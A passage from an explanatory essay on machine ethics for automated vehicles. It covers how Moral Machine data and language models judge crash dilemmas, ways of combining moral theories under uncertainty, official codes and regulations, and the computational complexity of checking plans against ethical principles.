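| Adds six types of dilemma, such as human against animal | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The researchers found the missing rules by looking at cases where the network predicted players' choices better than the simple model did. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, players spared the woman 78% of the time. The simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for jaywalking and swerving outweighed the value it gave her life. Players evidently disregarded jaywalking and swerving when choosing between a human and an animal.

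This is a strong reply to the worry about hidden reasons, at least for dilemmas that 42 inputs can describe, but a camera image contains far more information. Readable rules also make bad reasons visible without removing them. For example, Agrawal and colleagues noticed that players no longer strongly preferred humans to animals when all the humans were criminals, and they planned to add a rule for this to make the model more accurate. The rule would improve predictions of human choices, but it would be appalling for a car to follow it.

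### Language models as moral judges

Language models absorb a great deal of moral opinion from the text they learn from, so a developer could simply ask one what a car should do. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human averages. This distance *D* shrank as the size *S* grew:

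$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance through size alone would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among small models.

Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment" and treats it as a sign of more reliable moral judgement, but it measures agreement with the players. A model with a distance of zero would favour executives over homeless people exactly as much as the players did.

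An average can also hide how a model reaches its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, notes that language models often turn mild human preferences into nearly absolute ones. Among the 19 older models that Jin and colleagues tested in 107 languages, GPT-4o mini saved humans over pets every time. If 60% of people prefer one outcome and a model picks it in every dilemma, its answers don't reflect the preference of the other 40%. A car also has to pick one outcome, since it can only take one path, but a regulator who consulted the model would get a false impression of consensus.

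The answers also depend on things that should be irrelevant. Jin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was among the models closest to human preferences, but its distance from them was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, on a scale with a maximum of 2.45. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tested models told to answer as a particular kind of person, and found that a political identity shifted their choices most. A car that used such a model would need a fixed prompt, and whoever wrote it would be making part of the moral decision.

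Nearly all of this evidence comes from dilemmas with two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to 307 dilemmas about giving advice and about the conduct of AI agents. The choices of both people and 15 language models changed substantially, and many preferred the compromise to either original option. The language models were also much more likely to choose an alternative if GPT-5 had written it, while people chose alternatives at similar rates whoever the author was. If traffic dilemmas work the same way, a car trained on forced choices between two victims may learn preferences that people would abandon if slowing down earlier were an option.

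## Choosing and combining theories

The procedures give widely different answers about what the car should do when the cyclist falls. The table lists fourteen verdicts on the worked case. An asterisk marks a test that treats every collision as certain.

| Procedure | Brake in lane | Mount the pavement | Steer into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral label against pavement driving | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
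| Ranked rules against collisions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, read strictly | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Universal law, to keep the cyclist unhurt | Depends on the model | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm* | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimovian* | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm* | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
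| Double effect* | Forbidden | Permitted unless labelled as bad | Permitted |
| Least total harm* | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Least expected harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Leben's maximin | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Munich planner, equal weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Forbidden states (any injury) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exemplary journeys | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

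Seven of the fourteen theories each single out one manoeuvre, with three favouring the barrier, two the pavement and two braking. Three others forbid every manoeuvre, and one permits them all.

Some of this disagreement comes from the inputs. "Least total harm" and "least expected harm" are the same utilitarian principle, and they differ here only because the first leaves out the probability of each harm. Better data would not reconcile do-no-harm with maximin, though, because do-no-harm is about what the car's own actions cause, while maximin is about how the worst-off person fares. The car can take only one path, so its designers have to pick one theory or combine several.

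### Constraints first, welfare second

Radiation safety already combines ethical theories. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who matched the field's three requirements to the three families of moral theory. An exposure must be justified (virtue), the overall balance of benefit and harm should be as good as possible (utilitarianism), and no individual may exceed a dose limit (deontology). Matching justification to virtue is a stretch, but the dose limit clearly constrains a calculation of welfare. Goodall expects automated vehicles to need a combination too.

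In the worked case, a designer could first rule out driving on the pavement and then minimise expected harm. The car would steer into the barrier, where the risk is 0.20, instead of braking, where it is 0.30. If the designer used do-no-harm as the constraint, braking would be the only option left, so expected harm would not affect the choice and the car would brake even if it were certain to hit the cyclist.

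A combination of theories can also miss something that neither theory covers. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate a rescue vehicle on a grid. Its user has sent it to save a victim, John, before a deadline, and driving through a hazard zone breaks a rule and takes extra time. In their main example, a utilitarian vehicle drives through hazards, makes a detour to pick up another victim, Sheila, and reaches John too late. A vehicle that combines utilitarian reasoning with the rule avoids the hazards but makes the same detour and also reaches him too late. A third vehicle, which also keeps its commitments, refuses the detour, saves John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

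The detour results partly from a short planning horizon. The vehicle compares its utility now with its utility just after picking up the new victim, so it ignores any death the delay causes later. Still, the example is a useful warning for car designers, who could combine traffic law with harm reduction and overlook the car's duty to its own passenger.

### A strict order of priority

Designers can rank whole theories, as a rulebook ranks traffic rules. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that uses a *weak lexicographic ordering*, in which theories can share a rank. People can place one theory above another if they are sure it matters more, or rank the two equally if they are unsure. The planner handles uncertain outcomes by *hypothetical retrospection*, which means checking whether a decision would still seem defensible in hindsight, given what the decision-maker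 knew at the time.

The ranking comes from the "stakeholders", the people who must approve the system before it goes into use. They may be owners, regulators or people its decisions affect. In the worked case, owners might rank the passenger's safety first, while pedestrians might prioritise a rule against driving on the pavement. The planner can apply either ranking, but someone has to decide which group's ranking it uses.

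### What a weight means

A weighted sum takes every theory into account at once. The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues combines Bayes, equality and maximin terms this way. The table shows each manoeuvre's total cost as the maximin weight changes and the Bayes and equality weights stay at 1.

| Maximin weight | Brake in lane | Mount the pavement | Steer into the barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
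| 0 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.200 | Pavement |
| 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.225 | Pavement |
| 0.17 | 0.402 | 0.243 | 0.2425 | Barrier |
| 0.30 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.275 | Barrier |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.450 | Barrier |

Because each manoeuvre endangers only one of the three people, the Bayes and equality terms add up to exactly that person's risk, and the maximin term is the harm they would suffer. If *p* is the probability of a collision, *H* the harm and *w* the maximin weight, the total cost is

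$$pH + wH = (p + w)H$$

The pavement and the barrier have equal costs when 0.09 + 0.9*w* = 0.20 + 0.25*w*, which gives *w* = 0.11 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.17. Braking never has the lowest cost because the barrier's risk and harm are both lower.

In this formula, giving the maximin term a weight of 0.17 has the same effect as adding 0.17 to every collision probability. A designer could justify that weight if they thought the prediction software underestimated every probability by about that much, and engineers could check this by comparing its predictions with recorded traffic. A weight of 1 would be much harder to defend this way, since it would raise a probability of 0.1 to 1.1, and a probability can't exceed 1. A Rawlsian might still defend it, because maximin gives priority to the worst-off person even when the probabilities are accurate.

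Equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues tested as an example, do not give the terms equal influence. Across the three manoeuvres, the maximin term varies by 0.65 and the Bayes term by only 0.07, so the maximin term affects the result far more. A designer could rescale each term to run from 0 for the best manoeuvre to 1 for the worst. With equal weights, the pavement would then score 1.00 and the barrier 1.05, so the car would mount the pavement. But the Bayes and equality terms measure the same risk in this case, so that sum counts it twice. Counting it once gives 1.00 for the pavement and 0.52 for the barrier, so the car would choose the barrier.

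*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) replaces trial and error with an algorithm that selects weights to make a learning agent respect a ranked list of norms. This is useful when people agree on the ranking but don't know which weights would enforce it, though it does not help them choose the ranking.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

Designers may be unsure which theory is right, much as a car is unsure whether a pedestrian will step out. Kyle Bogosian, as *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports, argues that with so much disagreement among ethicists, a machine that follows a single theory is statistically unlikely to be right. The most popular proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

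$$\sum_i p_i\,C_i(a)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the decision-maker's *credence* in theory *i*, or how strongly they believe it is true, and *C*ᵢ(*a*) is how good or bad action *a* is according to that theory. Bhargava and Kim applied the idea to cars in a 2017 book chapter, *Autonomous vehicles and moral uncertainty*. TU Delft describes related work by Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus on an AI system that makes transport policy decisions under moral uncertainty.

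Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.8 that only expected harm matters and 0.2 that driving on the pavement is also wrong in itself. Both theories measure harm in the same way, but the second adds a penalty *k* for using the pavement. The expected moral badness is then 0.09 + 0.2*k* for the pavement and 0.20 for the barrier, so the car should choose the barrier if *k* is above 0.55, a little more than half the badness of the worst possible injury.

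Neither theory supplies a value for *k*. A rule against driving on the pavement doesn't specify how bad breaking it is compared with injuring someone. Sceptics conclude that a person can't rationally hedge between theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Tarsney replies in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to provide a common scale. The two theories in the example share a measure of harm, which gives *k* a unit but doesn't determine its size.

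If a designer weights theories by credence and one theory treats an act as infinitely bad, that theory decides the matter however little credence it has. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. A designer with a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on pavement driving would have to obey the ban, even if every other theory favoured driving on the pavement.

### Voting and bargaining between theories

One way to avoid comparing theories is to follow whichever one has the highest credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two objections to this "my favourite theory" approach. First, the result depends on how finely one divides theories. Utilitarianism might lead with a credence of 0.4, but lose the lead if someone splits it into two versions with 0.2 each. Second, the approach ignores the stakes. If a theory with a credence of 0.51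 slightly favours one option, the approach selects that option even if it is enormously worse according to a theory with a credence of 0.49.

Voting between theories has similar problems. If the verdicts in the first table were counted as votes, the barrier would get the most support, since seven of the fourteen procedures permit it. But several of those procedures are closely related, and adding another version of expected-harm minimisation would add a vote for the pavement.

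A further problem arises when a car makes many decisions. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices. Majority voting is a simple example. Suppose a designer finds three theories equally credible, and the car makes three decisions. In each decision, the winning option is better by 1 according to two theories and worse by 10 according to the third, with a different theory outvoted each time. The total after three decisions is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 according to each theory, so all three rank the car's choices below the opposite choices.

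Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore bargaining as an alternative. They treat theories as players who try to improve on a *disagreement point*, the outcome if they fail to agree. The solution is the option with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the value theory *i* assigns to option *a*, and *d*ᵢ is the value it assigns to the disagreement point. Because the formula multiplies gains, changing a theory's units of value does not affect the result, so the theories need no common scale. Splitting a theory into two identical copies does not affect the result either.

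In the worked case, suppose that one theory minimises risk, another minimises the worst possible injury, and the car brakes in its lane if they don't agree. Compared with braking, mounting the pavement lowers the risk by 0.21 but raises the worst injury from 0.6 to 0.9, so the second theory would rule it out. Steering into the barrier lowers the risk by 0.10 and the worst injury by 0.35, so both theories would allow it. If the default (the disagreement point) were mounting the pavement instead of braking, no other manoeuvre would be acceptable under both theories, and the car would mount the pavement.

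The disagreement point is a metaphor, because theories do not negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Braking is a reasonable default for a car, but choosing it also requires a moral judgement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes that every theory handles uncertain outcomes by averaging them, which maximin does not do. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

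### Agents that combine principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri argue in their survey for using a variety of ethical approaches and list conflicts between principles as an open problem. In later work, Woodgate defends pluralism in more detail. Every principle has some counter-intuitive implications, so it makes sense to use each where it works best. The best combination probably depends on the context. Even if one principle were right everywhere, building it into AI could impose a doctrine on people who reasonably reject it.

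Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, tested a combination called PriENE in their simulated berry harvest. Each agent can collect only one colour of berry, and some colours are more plentiful than others. After each action, the software checks whether the society's total welfare, its equality and the well-being of its worst-off member have improved, worsened or stayed the same. Each check produces a *sanction*, a small reward or penalty, and the agent adds the average of the three to the ordinary reward it learns from. The ordinary reward represents a fourth principle, egoism.

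Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with agents that followed one principle each. They ran 1,000 episodes, each lasting until all the agents had died or 200 steps had passed. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Egoism | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Poorest agent's berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
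| Richest agent's berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

The combination did well on most measures and beat each single principle on that principle's own goal. The society using it had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a better-off poorest agent than the maximin society and more berries in total than the utilitarian society. Some of these margins are small, and Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary.

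The utilitarian society did not collect the most berries, and the maximin society did not do best for its poorest member. This suggests that the single-principle agents failed to learn what their principles required, so the results may show that a mixture of signals is easier to learn from rather than that pluralism is the better moral view.

The averaging rule would be a poor guide in the worked case. If each person's well-being is one minus their risk, both the pavement and the barrier improve on braking by all three measures, so both receive the full positive sanction, although one carries a risk of 0.09 and the other 0.20. Woodgate and Ajmeri also mention taking the most common sanction, or counting the action as bad if any principle does, but neither method would distinguish between the two manoeuvres.

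The simulation also differs greatly from traffic. Its agents have access to everyone's well-being, while a car can only estimate it from sensor data. Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to limit agents to local information, use more realistic scenarios, and mix agents that follow different principles. Roads would have such a mixture if manufacturers chose different ethics for their cars.

### Truth or compromise

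Whether one weight is better than another depends partly on what the weights are for. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) compares moral disagreement with two simpler kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is wrong, and their beliefs are evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is wrong, and they need a fair compromise. Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution because moral disagreement might call for either of these approaches, or for a moral theory that settles the matter regardless of who believes what.

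| Solution | What it does | Example for cars | What a weight would represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Applies a theory or an agreed principle | Leben's algorithm | Part of the theory |
| Compromise | Combines people's views fairly | Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system | How much support a view has |
| Epistemic | Treats people's views as evidence of moral truth | Maximising expected choiceworthiness | How likely a theory is to be true |

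Whether a weight is meant to reflect a compromise or moral truth affects what kind of research could settle it. Geisslinger and colleagues plan user studies of people's preferences, which suit a compromise. A survey is weaker evidence of moral truth. Robinson notes that a crowd asked to vote on physics would produce an inaccurate "folk physics", and a vote on morality might have the same problem.

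Robinson compares the solutions on practical and moral grounds and finds that most considerations do not clearly favour compromise over epistemic solutions. Both can give everyone an equal say and steer a system away from very unpopular decisions. Picking one contested theory does worst, because people who reject it may not accept the results. But a fixed theory is more predictable, since the other methods can give different answers depending on whose views they count. A car could avoid this by using weights that people had settled in advance, instead of the views of whoever was nearby. Robinson argues that the choice between the three solutions is best framed in terms of moral risk.

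### Passengers or a mandatory setting

In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger set the car anywhere from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the people on board. This would make passengers responsible for a moral choice that manufacturers would otherwise make. But pedestrians bear much of the risk and would have no say in the setting.

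Gogoll and Müller, also writing in 2017, argue for a mandatory setting because personal settings would create a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which everyone ends up worse off by acting in their own interest. In the worked case without the pavement option, an impartial car hits the barrier and exposes its passenger to a risk of 0.20, while an egoistic car brakes and exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.30. If people are passengers as often as cyclists and everyone chooses the impartial setting, each person faces a risk of 0.20 as a passenger and none as a cyclist. Anyone who switches to the egoistic setting removes their own risk as a passenger, whatever other people do. But if everyone switches, each person faces a risk of 0.30 as a cyclist, which is worse than the 0.20 they faced as a passenger before.

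This is a strong argument for a common rule, but it is weaker for people who rarely walk or cycle, since they might gain from egoistic cars even if everyone had one. Making a setting mandatory also requires choosing one, which brings back the disagreement about theories.

Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users to set the weights, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict if a passenger can lower the maximin weight from 0.30 to 0.10 and so send the car onto the pavement. A government could resolve this by fixing the weights that affect other people and letting the passenger adjust comfort and speed within a safe range. Leaving the choice to manufacturers is also risky, as Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, because companies can have perverse incentives to design algorithms that discriminate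 between groups of road users.

### Official codes and vehicle rules

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 principles in 2017. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the priority of human life over property and the ban on basing crash decisions on personal attributes. The commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those not involved, under the same principles.

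The code therefore combines constraints with a limited role for welfare. In the worked case, the last rule counts against mounting the pavement, since the pedestrian has no part in the emergency. The code gives no formula for choosing between the cyclist and the passenger, and it states that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable response to a true dilemma.

The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020 and put more emphasis on risk. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, calls for "shared ethical principles" and wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. This could support giving extra weight to the cyclist and the pedestrian, and so favour the barrier, but the group does not specify how much.

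Binding vehicle rules focus on evidence of safety. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. The two regulations may take effect on different dates.

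GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation, which requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test their software in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after sale. They must also write a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely. A session report on the drafts, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, says that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The standard is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which leaves room for moral judgement but does not name a theory to guide it.

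The EU's 2022 type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles sets two rules for situations where a risk to human life is unavoidable. The software may not weigh people by personal characteristics, and it may not give lower priority to protecting people outside the vehicle than to protecting those inside. The second rule would exclude the egoistic end of the ethical knob. Both rules are constraints that a utilitarian or a maximin planner could satisfy.

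The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer as a result. The first aim resembles virtue ethics because its standard is a model driver, and the second concerns overall results. The Act does not turn either aim into a rule for choosing whom to endanger.

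None of these codes or laws requires a car to follow a particular moral theory, and the published summaries of the UN rules don't mention one. The codes and laws exclude some choices, such as favouring the young, but leave manufacturers considerable freedom. For example, two companies could give the maximin term weights of 0.10 and 0.30. One company's car would then mount the pavement and the other's would hit the barrier, but both companies might be able to produce an acceptable safety case.

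## What is lost in translation to computable rules

Even if a regulator required every manufacturer to follow one moral theory, engineers would still have to turn that theory into software, and could lose part of it in the process. Fully checking an action against the theory might take longer than a car has to act. The theory might depend on words that nobody can define without making moral judgements. And once the software was running, people might have no agreed way to tell whether its decisions were right.

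### How long a check takes

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the input gets larger. They sort yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this plan permissible?", into *complexity classes*:

- *P* contains the questions a program can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Researchers usually call these questions tractable.
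- *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is one, because a filled-in grid is quick to check even if it was hard to find.
- *co-NP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- *PSPACE* contains the questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

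A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other question in it. Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against each of their principles.

| Principle | Class | What the program may have to go through |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | P | The label of each action in the plan |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete | Every combination of skipped actions |
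| Do no instrumental harm | co-NP-complete | Every combination of deleted effects |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same combinations, plus four quick checks |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every state that any plan could reach |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every plan that might avoid a harm |

For a plan with 20 steps, the deontological check requires reading 20 labels. The do-no-harm check requires working out what would have happened if the agent had skipped any combination of steps. Each step is either kept or skipped, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The table shows how long a program would take at a million combinations per second.

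| Steps in the plan | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 18 minutes |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 quintillion | About 36,500 years |

An investigator can prove that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle by naming one harm and the steps the car should have skipped, but a manufacturer may have to rule out every such combination to show that the plan was permissible.

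Lindner and colleagues give a reason to doubt that even a cleverer method could avoid checking most of the combinations for every plan. They start from 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets a row of switches to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and holds if at least one switch is in its named position. They then build a plan whose first steps each turn on one switch, so skipping a step leaves its switch off. Choosing which of these steps to skip therefore sets the switches, and skipping steps can avoid the plan's harm only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly check any plan for do-no-harm could also quickly solve any 3SAT puzzle, and therefore every other problem in NP.

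The utilitarian check is harder still because it compares the plan's final state with every state the agent could have reached. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a million states, and reaching a better one may take an enormous number of steps, so there may be no short proof even that a plan is impermissible. This matters less in traffic. If an alternative plan has to fit into the next few seconds, it can't have many steps, so a better one is a short proof that the original was impermissible. With that limit, the utilitarian check is in co-NP, as do-no-harm is.

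### Where P versus NP stands

The do-no-harm check is intractable only if P and NP are different classes. If they are the same, co-NP also equals P, and some fast method can check any plan. In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", a post on the blog *Computational Complexity* (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the question as still open. He is confident that the classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

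AI systems have recently settled two related questions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Researchers had regarded this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was, roughly, that the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches.

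That second result would not speed up a car's moral checks, because no computer could store an input large enough for the new algorithm to avoid exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Fortnow makes a similar point about P versus NP. If the classes are equal, the resulting algorithms might still be too slow to use, and if they differ, existing solvers may still work well on the problems people care about. The theory is therefore a reason for engineers to be cautious about large plans, but they can't use it to predict how long a particular check will take.

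### Whether a perfect moral machine is possible

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) extends this kind of analysis to all three families of moral theory. It illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients. A customer could rate each ingredient and take the ones with good ratings, which requires only 30 judgements. But ingredients that taste delicious separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may be horrible together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer would have to imagine all 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second.

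Driving actions combine in the same way. Either braking hard or steering sharply might avoid the fallen cyclist, but a car that does both on a wet road may skid.

Stenseke finds such obstacles almost everywhere. An agent that judges by outcomes has to trace uncertain causes through surroundings it can only partly observe, while other agents react to what it does. An agent that follows rules has to deduce conclusions from general statements and interpret their terms. An agent that learns virtues needs enough experience to learn from. Some of the resulting problems are *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case.

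Olson's Kantian logic permits a maxim only if no contradiction follows from willing it as a universal law. In a logic at least as rich as first-order logic, which can express statements about "every driver" and "some queue", a program searching for a contradiction will eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if there is none. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the test to a fixed list of road users, so that the program has only finitely many cases to try.

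Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The argument is sound if "perfect" means giving a theory's best answer in every possible situation, however large. No human driver meets that standard either. Stenseke does not infer that machine ethics is futile. In practice, designers have to give up the best answer for one that arrives in time, as they would for a self-driving ambulance.

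### Why a short list is easier

Complexity classes describe how much computation the hardest cases require as problems grow without limit. A car's problem may be small, and it may not be among the hardest of its size. For example, a planner that compares 400 trajectories calculates the expected harm of each and chooses the one with the least. Doubling the number of trajectories roughly doubles the computation.

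In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) judge plans by a ranked list of values, much as a rulebook does. They prove that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, while determining whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A planner that considers only a list of 400 plans can therefore find the best of them with 399 quick comparisons.

Comparing only sampled plans is a good answer to the worry about speed, but it changes the utilitarian principle. A better plan now counts against the chosen one only if the sampling included it.

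Treating a whole trajectory as a single action simplifies do-no-harm too, because the program then has only one action to skip. But the principle doesn't define where one action ends and the next begins, and the modeller's choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a car is heading for a pedestrian, swerves away, then swerves back and hits them. If the two swerves are encoded as one action, the principle permits it, because skipping it would leave the car on its original course and the pedestrian would still be injured. If they are encoded as two actions, the principle forbids the plan, because skipping the second swerve would save the pedestrian.

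### Who supplies the meaning

The deontological check is quick because a modeller has already decided which actions are wrong. Many of the earlier verdicts depended on similar decisions, such as whether to treat "keep the cyclist unhurt" as the car's goal or whether to mention the queue in a maxim.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes building machine-checkable values into the development of AI systems and demonstrates the idea with a short program. The program ranks protecting life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, respecting autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40, and the numbers give only an order. It compares actions rank by rank, counting the values each action violates rather than measuring how badly it violates them. A ban on discrimination sits outside the ranking as a strict rule, so the program rejects any action that breaks it if another action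 breaks no strict rule.

In one scenario, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and lying would violate truthfulness. The program ranks protecting life above truthfulness, so it selects the lie without needing a written exception for lies that save lives. It also records that the lie violated truthfulness, which a written exception would have hidden.

In another scenario, an assistant can steer a user with misleading emotional pressure, or present the facts and leave the choice to the user. The program rejects the emotional pressure because somebody has marked it as violating autonomy. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program cannot establish whether such a mark fits the real conversation. If the mark is wrong, the program will still apply its rules correctly, but to a false description.

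In the worked case, the first value would be "avoid actions creating substantial danger to human life", and someone would have to decide how much risk is substantial. If the limit is a risk of 0.15, braking and hitting the barrier both violate the value, so the car mounts the pavement. If the limit is 0.25, only braking violates it, and the pavement and the barrier tie on this value. If it is 0.05, all three manoeuvres violate the value and tie. When actions tie at every rank, the program reports that its values do not decide between them. Reporting the tie is more honest than choosing arbitrarily, but the car still needs some other way to choose.

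Yes-or-no values also fit driving badly. Grandi and colleagues note that their system has trouble with values that an agent can satisfy to some degree. Leaving a cyclist room is such a value, since a gap of 1.4 metres still partly satisfies it when the rule requires 1.5.

### Particularism

Some philosophers think that better definitions would not solve this problem. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no longer a reason if it turns out that they stole the book from a library.

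Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is usually considerate. On a road with two lanes in the same direction, the same courtesy can be a reason against stopping, because it may invite the pedestrian to walk into the path of a car in the other lane, which the stopped car hides from view.

If particularists are right, a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula for moral judgement. A planner that scores an action by

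$$V = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

gives each feature *f*ᵢ a fixed weight *w*ᵢ. "Stops for a pedestrian" therefore always raises the score or always lowers it, whatever the other features are. A designer can add a term for "stops for a pedestrian while another lane is moving", and another for each further complication, but particularists expect the list of complications never to end.

A related argument concerns words such as "reckless" and "considerate", which both describe and evaluate conduct. Suppose a programmer defines reckless driving as exceeding the speed limit by 30 km/h. This definition wrongly includes an ambulance speeding to an emergency on an empty road, and misses a driver who passes a school in fog at exactly the limit. The programmer can add clauses about emergencies, fog and schools. But reckless driving means taking a risk without sufficient justification, and deciding what justifies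 a risk is a moral judgement. John McDowell similarly argued that someone who did not share the evaluative outlook behind such a word could not predict how people would apply it to new cases.

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, the standard for dangerous driving is conduct that falls far below what is expected of a "competent and careful driver". This isn't a purely physical definition either, and a court has to judge what such a driver would do.

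### The generalist's reply

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can answer that the examples describe the relevant features too superficially. The book should be returned because it belongs to the other person, and if it turns out to be stolen, that feature is absent rather than reversed. The car should stop for the pedestrian because of the pedestrian's safety, which still counts in the same direction when stopping would put them in danger. On this view, designers should give weights to basic features such as the risk of injury, and leave "stops for a pedestrian" out of the formula.

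Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue more generally in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that right actions must share a pattern. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could not do if there were no pattern to learn. A machine might learn it as well.

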